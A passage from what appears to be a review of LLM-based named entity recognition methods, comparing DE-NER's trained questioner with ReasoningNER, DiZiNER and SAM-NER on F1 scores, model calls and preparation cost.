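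The questioner is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. To train it without human labels, Zhang and Liu ran several discussions of each sentence and took a majority vote on the entities. They then trained the questioner on the discussion whose result came closest to the vote.

The main experiments use GPT-3.5 for the other two roles. That model was several generations old when the paper appeared in August 2026. The table compares plain prompting with discussion, and its middle column shows results with a questioner that did not have the special training.

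| Test set | Model that answers | Plain prompt | Untrained questioner | Trained questioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 news data | GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| WikiGold (Wikipedia) | GPT-3.5 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| GENIA (biomedical abstracts) | GPT-3.5 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 2003 news data | GPT-4o-mini | 75.5 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| 2003 news data | Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 48.6 | 25.6 |
| MIT Restaurant | GPT-4o-mini | 35.1 | 40.0 | 42.4 |
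| MIT Restaurant | Qwen3-14B | 47.9 | 54.3 | 53.8 |

(For GPT-3.5, and in both restaurant rows, these are the best scores with two, three or four questions, which slightly favours the discussions.)

With GPT-3.5, the full method gained 3 to 4 points. On the news data, the gain fell to 0.7 points with the stronger GPT-4o-mini, and Mistral-7B did much worse with the method than with a plain prompt. On the restaurant queries, both newer models gained 6 to 7 points, so discussion still helps where a dataset's labels are unusual. But with Qwen3-14B, the untrained questioner did slightly better than the trained one, so the special training did not produce the gain there.

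On the news data, F1 rose most in the catch-all "miscellaneous" class, from 21.2 to 49.6 with GPT-3.5. The prompt shown in the paper lists only the names of the types, and the name "miscellaneous" gives little indication of what belongs in the class. A one-sentence definition might have produced some of the same gain with a single model call. For GENIA, the prompt also includes an instruction to follow the dataset's annotation guidelines but not the guidelines themselves, so the instruction can help only if the model learned them in pretraining.

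### What each method addresses and what it costs

| Method | Main problem it addresses | Calls per new text | Preparation | Gain over a plain prompt, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningNER | Poor training labels, answering without analysis | 1, with long output | Relabelling Pile-NER, two stages of training | 7.0 on the usual seven sets |
| DiZiNER | Unwritten annotation rules | 1 | About $40 per dataset, no training | No comparison on the test sets |
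| SAM-NER | Choosing a familiar broad type over a narrow one | 4 | Training an extractor and a classifier | No comparison |
| DE-NER | Vague types, missed entities | 6 to 10 | Training the questioner | 0.7 to 7.3, but a loss with Mistral-7B |

The amount of computation these methods need differs most for large collections. For 10,000 texts, DE-NER with two questions per text needs 60,000 model calls. DiZiNER needs up to 3,000 annotation calls to prepare (25 texts, eight models, five rounds and three settings), plus some for the supervisor, and then 10,000 calls to one small model. SAM-NER took about two hours to process CrossNER's 2,505 sentences on one GPU, or 2.9 seconds per sentence, though without the usual software for speeding up such models.

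Labelling a small number of examples may take fewer resources than any of these methods. In the disambiguation study, Haffoudhi and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter reranker 100 labelled mentions from each new subject. Its accuracy rose from 77.6 to 83.8, the same as the best reasoning model had reached without labels, and it did not write out any reasoning.
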